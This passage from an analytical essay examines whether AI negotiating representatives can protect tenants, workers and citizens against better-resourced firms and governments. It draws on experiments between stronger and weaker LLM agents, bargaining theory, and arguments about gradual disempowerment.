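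The weaker side may be able to influence m through the form of the negotiation. A landlord's system has much less room to use its advantage in a ten-page standard lease with a price list for damage than in a 90-page contract that the landlord can rewrite every month. A law requiring the short lease would help tenants even if their representatives did not improve.

Theory can't determine m for a lease or a benefit appeal, so researchers have to measure it by letting unequal agents negotiate and recording who gets what. They also need to measure the total value of a deal separately from how the two sides divide it, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models mainly created more value, while the split depended heavily on which company's model each side used. If m is close to 1 for the dealings that matter most, Kulveit is right to expect the cheaper representative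 to lose. If it is closer to 0.1, Greenblatt's proposal could work despite a very large cognition gap.

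## What experiments with unequal AI negotiators have found

Since 2025, several research groups have had stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with each other and recorded who got what. These experiments mostly compare models by general ability rather than computing power, so they do not report the exponent m from the contest formula. But they give some idea of how much a person loses by having a weaker agent.

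### A market in second-hand goods

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because people traded their own belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and nobody could step in, even to approve a sale.

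Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants didn't find out which market it was until they had filled in a survey.

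For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user roughly an eighth of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

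The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. When the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other saw their results side by side, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A tenant would see only one outcome, so she would have even less reason to suspect that her representative was weak, or to replace it.

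Better instructions might not make up for having a weaker AI negotiator. In Anthropic's experiment, some participants asked their AI to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Those who asked for hard bargaining sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that other research has found that prompting has a larger effect.

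All of this happened among colleagues trading cheap goods, in a market that Anthropic did not try to make competitive. A landlord with 4,000 flats has more to gain from bargaining hard than those colleagues did.

### Cars, houses and list prices

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a much wider range of models on larger purchases, though only in simulation. They had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model.

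The study measured how the gap between models affected prices, using 39 negotiations that all the compared pairings had completed. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, played both sides. Weaker models that replaced it as the buyer paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and those that replaced it as the seller received 7 to 14 per cent less.

The larger figure is calculated from prices, although both the paper and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describe it as a loss of up to 14 per cent of profit. The loss of profit would be much greater. If a dealer buys a car for $20,000 and would normally sell it for $24,000, a price 14 per cent lower takes away about $3,400 of the $4,000 profit.

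The buyers' losses look small partly because the available discount was small. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other settled only about 6 per cent below the retail price, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid only 6.5 per cent more. The weaker agents did badly relative to that discount. GPT-3.5, from the model family behind the first ChatGPT, got 3 per cent off, half as much as DeepSeek-R1.

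A public price thus seems to have limited the damage a weak agent could do. A law requiring landlords to publish their rents and stick to them might protect tenants in the same way. But people looking for work are selling their labor, and without a minimum wage or a published pay scale, no similar limit stops an employer's agent from pushing their pay down.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger versions generally got better deals in both roles, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. This is some of the clearest evidence that a better model helps, since all six came from the same family.

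### A larger total and a smaller share

A stronger agent may hurt a weaker counterpart, but it may also find a deal that is better for both. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. They ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The agents divided up items that they valued differently, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which public projects to fund.

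More capable agents created more value in total, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Whether the weaker side gains depends on which effect is larger. In the earlier lease example, a renewal was worth $475 a month to the landlord and tenant together. Suppose equal agents would split that evenly, giving the tenant $237.50. The landlord then upgrades to a more capable agent, which proposes a longer lease that raises the total to $525. The tenant is better off if she gets 48 per cent of this ($252), but worse off if she gets 40 per cent ($210).

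Zhang and colleagues report that play goes from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis version of the work, defines a fair deal in the item and treaty games as the Nash bargaining solution, the deal for which the two sides' gains multiplied together are highest. If two people can share $100 and get nothing without a deal, the solution is $50 each, because 50 × 50 is more than 60 × 40 or the product of any other split. By this standard, an agent that gets much more than its share under the solution is exploiting its opponent.

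The type of negotiation also mattered. According to Zhang and colleagues, differences in capability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games. But the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the treaty and item games, while players in the funding game mainly had trouble coordinating. It's therefore too early to say that treaty bargaining would protect anyone.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that raising an agent's capability improved its results less consistently in games where the players' interests conflicted most. This may help the tenant, since an argument over rent alone is a pure conflict.

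### When the better model gets less

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a person could protect herself just by choosing the highest-ranked model she could afford. In the study, six models traded an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so any price in between would benefit both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two have similar scores on general benchmarks.

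*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives more detail on what determines the split. In most of its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over how many units the buyer would order and the total price. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Each round of delay made a deal worth less to each side, and the agents knew how much less.

The experiment included a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, and a weaker one, GPT-5-mini, in every combination. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

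| Buyer's model | Share against GPT-5-mini as seller | Share against GPT-5.2 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Suppose the tenant is the buyer and both sides start with GPT-5-mini. If the landlord upgrades to GPT-5.2, her share falls by 6.7 percentage points. If she then upgrades too, she regains only 2.7 of those points, and a difference that small might be due to chance. GPT-5.2 was apparently better at getting a high price as a seller than at getting a low one as a buyer.

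Differences between companies' models could be just as large. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When the three companies' best models bargained with one another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67 per cent of the profit as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27 per cent as a seller. Yet Qwen3-Max was about as good as the others at finding efficient deals when it bargained with itself.

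A person choosing a representative would therefore need to know how well it performs in the role she will have. But these were contests between leading models, so they don't show that a good bargaining style could make up for a very large difference in ability.

How much each side lost by waiting had the largest effect. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 per cent when each round of delay cost the seller 60 per cent of the deal's value and the buyer 10 per cent. With those costs reversed, the buyer got about 26 per cent. That 41-point difference is more than twice the 17-point difference between having the stronger model as buyer and as seller. A tenant who has to move by Friday loses more by waiting, and a better model might not make up for that disadvantage.

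In the study's main design, patience also accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split and capability for only 8 per cent, but the design explained only about 15 per cent of all the variation. The 8 per cent figure understates how much capability matters, because it comes from negotiations in which both sides used the same model, so neither could have an advantage in capability.

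Every model split the profit more equally than theory predicts. In the main experiment, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would have received about 13 per cent of the profit if both had played perfectly, but received 40 per cent. This tendency towards equal shares helps the weaker side for now, but a company may be able to remove it by training its agents to maximize profit.

### Knowing what the other side wants

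A capable system could use a landlord's tenancy records to guess what each tenant cares about. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that such guesses often don't help today's agents negotiate.

In one experiment, two copies of the same model negotiated the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had private priorities. In some trials one agent received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The results use a scale on which 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal.

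When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough that it might be due to chance, but the seller clearly did not gain. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 22 per cent.

The agents' written reasoning helps explain why. Informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers tended to offer buyers what they wanted without demanding anything in return. For example, a seller that knew the buyer wanted a luxury interior might include one without raising the price. Cosentino and colleagues tried requiring both agents to name something they wanted in exchange before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach a deal.

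*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that every one captured less value when the other side gave useful hints about its position. Grok 4.20 was the best at working out what kind of opponent it faced, but its results were only average.

The final price in the car negotiations depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues also found that opening offers strongly predicted final prices, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A representative might therefore help its principal just by making a good opening offer. However, who made the first offer hardly mattered in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, perhaps because both agents could calculate each other's profits.

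These results suggest that a landlord's records currently help its AI agent less in negotiation than one might fear. But it seems better training could fix the agent's weakness. A landlord can also avoid the problem by using ordinary software to calculate a rent from the records, as RealPage's customers did, and telling the agent not to go lower.

### Better models and longer thinking

Money can buy a better model, more thinking time or more copies. The evidence is strongest for better models. The more capable model from the same company generally got better terms in Project Deal, in the Qwen2.5 comparison and in the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The ranking is less reliable across companies, but Zhang and colleagues still found that stronger agents took more overall.

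Better models also make fewer serious mistakes. Models in the weakest of the three tiers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model that does reason this way, accepted one in only 2.9 per cent of cases. To avoid these mistakes, a model seems to need a minimum level of capability rather than constant improvement to keep up with its opponents, and inexpensive models already come close to that level.

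Longer thinking has had much less effect. Zhang and colleagues found that giving agents larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve their bargaining. In the supply-chain experiment, GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner with more reasoning effort, but the total profit (before delay costs) and how the two sides split it did not clearly change. Both sides apparently used the same setting, though, so this trial didn't test what happens when only one side thinks longer.

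This is unlike Hex, where a program with less training could make up for it by using extra time during the game to examine more positions. An agent in a short negotiation has only a few messages and numbers to think about, and after a while it may have nothing more to work out. If so, a tenant has less to fear from a landlord that lets its model run for hours, but she also can't make up for having an older model by giving it more time.

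In the experiments, the AI negotiators could use extra computing only to think longer about the conversation. A landlord could instead use it to search public records, rehearse against a copy of the tenant's model, or compare the results of thousands of earlier negotiations. A finding that longer thinking adds little during a conversation is not evidence about the value of that preparation.

There is even less evidence about running many copies, although this is where companies have the largest lead. Zhang and colleagues included games with up to ten agents, but the extra agents were players with their own interests. None of these experiments had a thousand agents working together against a single representative.

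### A weak agent or no agent

Greenblatt's proposal could be worthwhile even if the stronger side always gets the better deal, as long as having a weak representative is better than having none, and some evidence suggests it usually would be. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from a business-school negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had spent a semester studying negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that older models were at least comparable to people in a different bargaining game, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieving 62 per cent of the possible gains and humans 59 per cent. A tenant who hates haggling might do better with an agent like these than on her own.

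*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of giving people AI representatives. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with real money at stake. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a delegate could make the move itself. All three used the same model, and players could ignore it on any turn.

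Groups in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 54 per cent of the possible gains. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, whereas the adviser and the coach made hardly any difference. The evidence for the delegate is tentative, because the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, people preferred the adviser, so they might choose the kind of representative that helps them less.

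About half of the benefit went to people who weren't using the delegate on that turn, because the delegates proposed trades that were good for both sides. This is encouraging for anyone without a representative, but everyone in the game had access to the same model, so nobody faced an opponent with a stronger one.

A bad representative can also be worse than none, because it can make mistakes that a person acting alone would probably make less often. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison went over the buyer's budget in 12 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 6 per cent, and even some of the stronger models in 2 or 3 per cent. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. Many agents also told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and some then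 paid more than the retail price.

A simple program could prevent the worst of them by blocking any deal above a limit, such as the tenant's $2,550 a month, even if the landlord's agent had persuaded her representative to accept it. With a check like this, a modest representative seems likely to leave most people better off in an ordinary negotiation.

That is still an inference from several different experiments. A direct test would have some people bargain alone against a strong agent and others bargain through a weaker agent against the same opponent. Project Deal could have made this comparison, but it had no market in which people traded for themselves. Trials of legal representation in housing courts come closer to measuring the value of an advocate, but the advocates were human.

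### What the experiments leave out

Most of these studies found modest losses for the weaker side, but the gaps in ability were also modest, so the results offer a tenant only limited reassurance. The weaker agents were ordinary commercial models or small open ones, and each usually faced a single copy of a better model. A landlord with a thousand times as much cognition as its tenant might use tactics that never came up in these studies. Nor can the results simply be extrapolated to a gap that large, because the advantage might level off as models improve, or it might suddenly grow when one side learns to do something the other can't detect.

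Most of the negotiations were also one-off. A real landlord negotiates with the same tenant every year and could remember which arguments worked, while the tenant could remember bad treatment and refuse to renew. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, found marked differences in how readily the models forgave or exploited a partner in repeated games. A representative could cost the tenant a little more every year if it forgives too easily, or lose her the flat over a misunderstanding if it never forgives.

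The experiments also didn't allow for much coercion. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree. In Project Deal, someone who didn't sell a snowboard kept it. No agent could threaten to evict the person on the other side, report them to the authorities or stop their benefits. Where one side can do these things, the other side's agent may have to accept a terrible offer even if it understands the situation perfectly.

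Almost everything at stake in these experiments was money or something the researchers could score like money. None of the experiments tested whether an agent could keep a person from signing away a legal right, or defend them against an opponent that could also change the rules.

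## What people would still have to bargain with

Both sides in the negotiation experiments had something the other wanted, but a worker whom machines have replaced may have nothing the other side wants. One commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, the same one who saw no good time for representatives to arrive, supposes that everyone in the world has a loyal representative and asks what it could do for a manual labourer of below-average intelligence whom robots hopelessly outclass. The labourer has hardly any resources to bargain with, and a clever adviser doesn't change that. The commenter's only suggestions are sarcastic, such as marching on the data centres or taking chief executives hostage.

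### What skill can and can't change

Economists have a formula that separates bargaining skill from everything else a person brings to a negotiation. It extends the Nash bargaining solution to two sides of unequal skill:

share = d₁ + w(S − d₁ − d₂)

S is the total that the two sides can divide if they agree. The person's outside option is worth d₁, and the other side's is worth d₂. The person's bargaining skill, w, ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the two sides are equally skilled. Each side gets at least the value of its outside option, and w sets the person's share of the remainder.

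Suppose there are 100 units to divide and the other side would get nothing without a deal. (The numbers in this section's examples are only illustrative.)

| Person's outside option (d₁) | Person's skill (w) | Person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 64 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

The person in the first row has a poor representative but still does better than the person in the second, whose representative is as good as the other side's. A person's outside option also matters more when the cognition gap is wider, because improving it helps a poor negotiator more than a good one. Raising d₁ from 0 to 10 adds 9 units to the person's share at a skill of 0.1, but only 5 at a skill of 0.5.

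In practice the two aren't fully separate, because a stronger system can persuade a tenant that other flats cost more than they do. The other side may also be able to punish refusal. If it can threaten to impose a loss of 50 on a person who won't agree, d₁ is −50, and at a skill of 0.1 she signs and ends up with −35, because refusing would leave her with −50. A firm can rarely make such a threat legally, but a government can fine and imprison people. An enforceable right that rules out the threat brings d₁ back to 0 and raises her share to 10, even if her representative is no better.

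The formula also explains why the labourer's case is so hard. Suppose a clerk's work is worth $60,000 a year to a firm, and she could live on a $12,000 benefit without a job. If she left, the firm would struggle to replace her and would make only $10,000 from the post that year. That leaves $38,000 to bargain over. If she bargains as skilfully as the firm, she gets half of it and earns $31,000. With a bargaining skill of 0.1, she gets a tenth and earns $15,800.

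Then an AI system becomes able to do the same work for $5,000 a year. The firm can now make $55,000 without her, so it will never pay her more than $5,000, which is less than her benefit. Even a very good representative couldn't negotiate a deal that both she and the firm would accept. The cognition gap didn't cause this, and closing the gap wouldn't reverse it.

### What people can withhold from firms

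Labour is the main thing most people can withhold, either by striking or by refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI weakens both, since a firm with AI workers can keep running through a strike, and a harmful industry can easily find competent AI workers. Workers have also benefited from being hard to replace. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI*, calls AI the industrialization of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and was slow to scale up. An experienced accountant who threatens to resign has much less leverage if the firm can start another copy of a model that afternoon.

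Some protections give firms a reason to replace people. A firm that hires a person has to comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, but it has few equivalent costs when it uses an AI system. A representative that wins better conditions for a worker could therefore lead the firm to automate her job sooner. Older machines created the same problem, but they mostly took over narrow tasks, and workers could move to other ones.

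People can also take their business elsewhere. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so firms can't ignore it. AI representatives might be especially good at using this leverage, because they could check every supplier's record and switch without any effort from the customer. But most people get their spending money from work. A boycott by people who have lost their wages would cost a firm little, and by then the firm might be selling mostly to other businesses run by AI.

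Property gives people bargaining power for longer than their labor does, because an owner doesn't have to be useful to anyone. A family that owns the last plot a developer needs can hold out for a high price even if nobody would hire them. Someone who lives on dividends can also turn down a bad job, but most people own far too little to live on.

The freedom to leave improves a person's outside option. One commenter on Kulveit's post argues that people lose influence largely because they can't leave an economy that disempowers them, and that fusion power, nanotechnology and biotechnology could eventually let them live alone in space colonies without giving up much. That option would not depend on an employer or a ministry. But people would have to acquire the equipment while they could still afford it, and whoever controlled the launch sites could refuse to let them go. It would probably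 also come too late for anyone who loses a job in the next few years.

### How long firms will need people

Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago, told Greenblatt that humans and AI currently complement each other surprisingly well at cognitive work. He thinks about half of the AI industry's race towards autonomous agents comes from its culture and its leaders' particular beliefs, so developers could still build more tools that keep people useful. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post disagreed, arguing that a person working with an AI is almost always worth much less than an AI that can do the whole job, because real work involves a long tail of unusual cases and full automation captures at least 99 per cent of the value.

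High wages wouldn't settle the dispute in Laine's favour. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaves like this, workers could be earning more than ever a few years before they lose nearly all their leverage.

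Hiring and training might give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over. A law firm that expects to need few lawyers in ten years has a reason to stop training juniors now, even while its partners earn record fees. This might not show up in national employment figures for some time, because beginners are a small part of the workforce. But a fall in junior hiring wouldn't prove that AI caused it, since firms also hire fewer beginners when sales are weak or borrowing is expensive. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare beginners with experienced workers in the same occupations, and occupations exposed to AI with others in the same firms.

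Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The second measure could reveal a loss of influence that doesn't show up in pay. A manager whose job is to approve whatever an AI system recommends may keep her salary for years, but she would have little bargaining power.

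### What people can withhold from governments

Governments need people to vote, pay taxes and carry out orders. Even dictators need soldiers and police, and can't badly mistreat them or the part of the population they come from, because the security forces could overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. Officials also have some discretion over how they apply rules. A benefits officer can accept a form that arrives a day late, and a claimant's representative can ask for that.

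A government that automates these jobs loses less when people refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let the government predict unrest and stop it before protesters put real pressure on the state. People whose votes don't count might then also lose revolution, which has been their last resort.

Taxes give people a less visible form of leverage. A government that lives on its people's taxes does better when they are healthy, educated and productive, and it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. A rentier state, which gets most of its money from a source such as oil, doesn't have this reason to look after its people. People who pay little tax also tend to take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

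Economists call the poor performance of many resource-rich countries the resource curse, and *The Intelligence Curse* applies the idea to AI. Drago and Laine argue that capital, natural resources and control over AI will become overwhelmingly more important than people. A state or company that gets its income from AI would then earn little from educating a child or keeping a worker healthy, so it would have less reason to pay for either. This could happen without anyone in charge wanting people to suffer, because each cut would save money without reducing the state's or company's income. Exceptional talent would no longer be a way out of poverty, because AI would outdo even the most gifted people. Drago and Laine don't regard any of this as inevitable.

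Oil money doesn't always have these effects. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Good institutions can apparently survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway's government still needs most Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if a government could do without them. The danger may even be greater than the analogy with oil implies, because a government with oil money still needs people to serve as police, and AI could do that work.

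### Why states gave people rights

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks liberal democracy depended on this need. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies, and that competition pushed other countries to do the same. Governments also had to let people move around freely, he said, because people couldn't get to work or do business if they constantly had to ask permission.

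*Gradual Disempowerment* cites South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments invested in public education and the rule of law. Both became democracies about two generations later.

If AI can do both production and fighting, Duvenaud expects competition to push governments towards restricting protest. People without jobs could improve their position only by demanding a larger share of what AI produces, so many would become full-time activists. A state can tolerate occasional road blockades when most people have to be at work the next morning, but Duvenaud thinks it would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had time to protest as effectively as people can now. Governments would therefore restrict protest, and those that did so early could gain an advantage over those that didn't.

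On this argument, good representatives could make people's rights less secure, because the better they are at organizing protests and drafting complaints, the more reason a government has to stop them.

Duvenaud doesn't expect elections to prevent this. Voters might keep choosing politicians who promise to protect human jobs, but the politicians would have no workable way to slow automation while other countries pressed ahead. He points out that nobody got a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. He also fears that voters would turn against one another. If everyone lives on payments from a fixed budget, more money for one group means less for the rest, so each group has a reason to argue that others deserve less. He concedes that they could instead campaign together for a larger budget.

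Being needed can't fully explain why people have rights, though. Slave owners needed the labour of slaves but gave them no rights. Being needed helps people who are free to refuse, so their outside option matters as much as the value of their work. Democracies also support many people who will never work again. Retired people have votes and working relatives, but the support probably also reflects a widespread belief that abandoning them would be wrong. Duvenaud's argument implies that such beliefs will weaken once they become a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible over several generations, but he offers no strong evidence on how fast it would happen.

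### Keeping property and votes

People who lost their jobs would still have their shares and their votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as one reason to expect that people who already have power will keep it. But the labourer, who owns almost nothing, would have only the vote.

Duvenaud doubts that legal ownership would protect even the owners. Before the Industrial Revolution, he told Wiblin, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They still mostly missed out on the new wealth, and as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Greenblatt has a good answer, which is that an aristocrat whose representative used strategy stealing, meaning it copied the best investors, would have bought into the new industries early.

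Duvenaud's other example is the monarchy. Kings once held absolute power, but their successors kept the title while other people took over the decisions. The right to vote could likewise remain in law after elections had stopped deciding very much. Royal families still live comfortably, though, so people might lose their power and keep a decent livelihood. The comparison is less comforting for a whole population, because a country would have to spend far more to support tens of millions of unemployed people than to support one royal family.

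### Bargaining early

Greenblatt wants the public to understand what is coming so that people negotiate "while they still have power". The clerk in the earlier example and her colleagues could do this if they realized that the AI system was three years away. A strike would still cost the firm a lot, so they could agree not to strike in return for something that lasts.

If a firm promises people a yearly payment while it still needs them, it will have little reason to keep paying once it no longer does. Shares in their own names are safer, because to take them back the firm would have to attack shareholders' rights, which its richest owners also depend on. An early bargain seems most likely to last if powerful people would hurt themselves by breaking it. Constitutional rights can work in the same way when judges, politicians and rich people also rely on them.

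Greenblatt himself suspects that AI progress will be too fast for public awareness to help much. Laine thinks the value of explaining the problem and passing laws falls steeply as progress accelerates, because there is less time for either. But he says faster progress also lets people do much more with AI in the last years when their labour counts, and so gain power faster. He suggests trying out new methods of coordination now, because governments are more likely to adopt something that has already worked elsewhere.

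If wages rise before they collapse, workers will have to make their largest demands while they are doing well and see little need to. Governments and companies can use the same years to strengthen their own position. Early bargaining still looks like the best use of a representative for someone with a job and no savings. It would not help people who have already lost their jobs unless those still working bargain for them too.

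### Whether abundance makes people cheap to protect

If AI makes the economy much larger, protecting people could cost so little that they hardly need leverage. Suppose a country produces $80,000 per person each year, and a decent life costs $20,000 a year. Supporting everybody would take a quarter of its output. If output per person grew a hundredfold and the cost of a decent life stayed the same, it would take a quarter of one per cent, which even rulers who cared only slightly about other people might pay.

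The cost might not stay the same, because people need land and energy, which AI systems can also use. Suppose $5,000 of the $20,000 pays for land and energy, and their price rises a hundredfold along with the economy. A decent life would then cost $515,000 a year, or about 6.4 per cent of output. Supporting everyone would still be easier than it is today, but it would cost about 26 times as much as in the first case, which would give somebody a reason to object.

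Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects life to be comfortable, perhaps for a long time, before such shortages appear. He imagines a small group of people who have opted out of the economy and live in luxury on an acre of land. Others begin to see them as criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument and admits that people might keep collecting a small share forever.

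One commenter on Kulveit's post thinks people could live well even with no power, as pets do, if nearly all AI systems valued human survival and flourishing for their own sake. But an AI aligned to a company would protect outsiders only as far as the company told it to, and people with no power would have no remedy if the company changed its mind.

A public income gives people bargaining power against employers, but not against a government that can stop it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on state support instead of paying taxes, the state gains economic leverage over them. Suppose the tenant receives $20,000 a year from the government. That is now her outside option when she negotiates with an employer, so she can refuse a bad job, and even a weak representative can't be talked into accepting less. Her outside option against the government is still zero, because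 an official who wanted her to drop a complaint could threaten to stop the payments. A court that enforced her right to the income would remove that threat for as long as the government obeyed it. If the government stopped obeying, her best protection would be having many other people who depended on the same payment and were prepared to defend it together.

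## Whether many small representatives can act together

People can defend a payment together only if their representatives agree on what to do. Kulveit's second argument is that agreeing will be much harder for these representatives than for a company's agents. He supposes that companies have more AI than individuals, but not cleverer AI. A company can design its agents to work together and share whatever they learn. Individuals' agents serve different people who want different things, so Kulveit expects them to run into collective action problems, where everyone would gain if all acted together but each person has a reason not to. Companies and states could then slowly gain an advantage over people even if no agent ever outsmarted another.

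A commenter replied that companies don't have all the coordination power, because AI representatives can coordinate much better than human negotiators. Tenants in 4,000 flats might need months of meetings to agree on a demand, while their representatives could compare positions in seconds. But the commenter assumed that the representatives share values, which Kulveit doubts. The tenants all want lower rent but disagree about which repairs should come first. Kulveit doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and he wants developers to prioritize AI capabilities that help with coordination.

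### One firm against a million customers

A company's advantage in each dispute can be smaller than its total size suggests. A firm might have a million units of cognition and a million customers with one unit each. If all the customers dispute a charge on the same day, the firm has only one unit for each dispute. If 10,000 do, it has 100.

The firm gains more by working out a strategy once and reusing it. If it spends half its cognition on finding the best reply to complaints about the charge, every customer faces a reply that took 500,000 units of cognition to produce. Customers can match that only by pooling their own cognition. The figures in the table come from the contest formula in the theory section, with m = 0.3 and the assumption that a strategy works equally well in every dispute.

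| Situation | Customer's side | Firm's side | Customer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone disputes at once and nobody prepares | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The firm prepares and customers act alone | 1 | 500,000 | 2% |
| One customer in ten pools half a unit | 50,000 | 500,000 | 33% |
| All customers pool half a unit | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |

A pool can be useful even if not everyone joins. When one customer in ten joins, the members' chances rise from 2 to 33 per cent. If m were 1, though, the same pool would give them only a 9 per cent chance.

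### Repeat players

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a similar advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). His *Afterword* sums up the underlying distinction between "one-shotters," who go to court only occasionally, and "repeat players," who fight many similar cases over time. A landlord who takes 200 tenants to court every year learns which arguments work and can rewrite the lease after losing a case.

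A repeat player can also choose which cases to fight. Suppose the landlord charges all 4,000 tenants a legally doubtful fee of $20 a month, or $960,000 a year in total. One tenant brings a strong challenge. The landlord refunds her $240, she drops the case, and no judge rules on the fee. Her representative would be right to accept the refund, because it is all she wanted.

Repeat players seem to win more often. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reports that governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But governments and businesses also have more money. *A Classic at 25*, a critique of Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself matters.

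Shahidi and colleagues envisage agents that learn from millions of past transactions. Such agents could give one-shotters much of a repeat player's knowledge without any collective action. But the landlord could still buy off the tenant with the strongest case, because a representative loyal to her has no reason to refuse her refund for the sake of the others. The tenants would have to act together to get a ruling.

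### Why groups fall apart

Suppose a lawsuit against the fee would cost $30,000, or $10 each if 3,000 tenants share it. If a court strikes down the fee for everyone, a tenant who paid nothing saves the same $240 as one who paid $10. A loyal representative might therefore advise its tenant to let the neighbours pay. If every representative gives the same advice, nobody sues.

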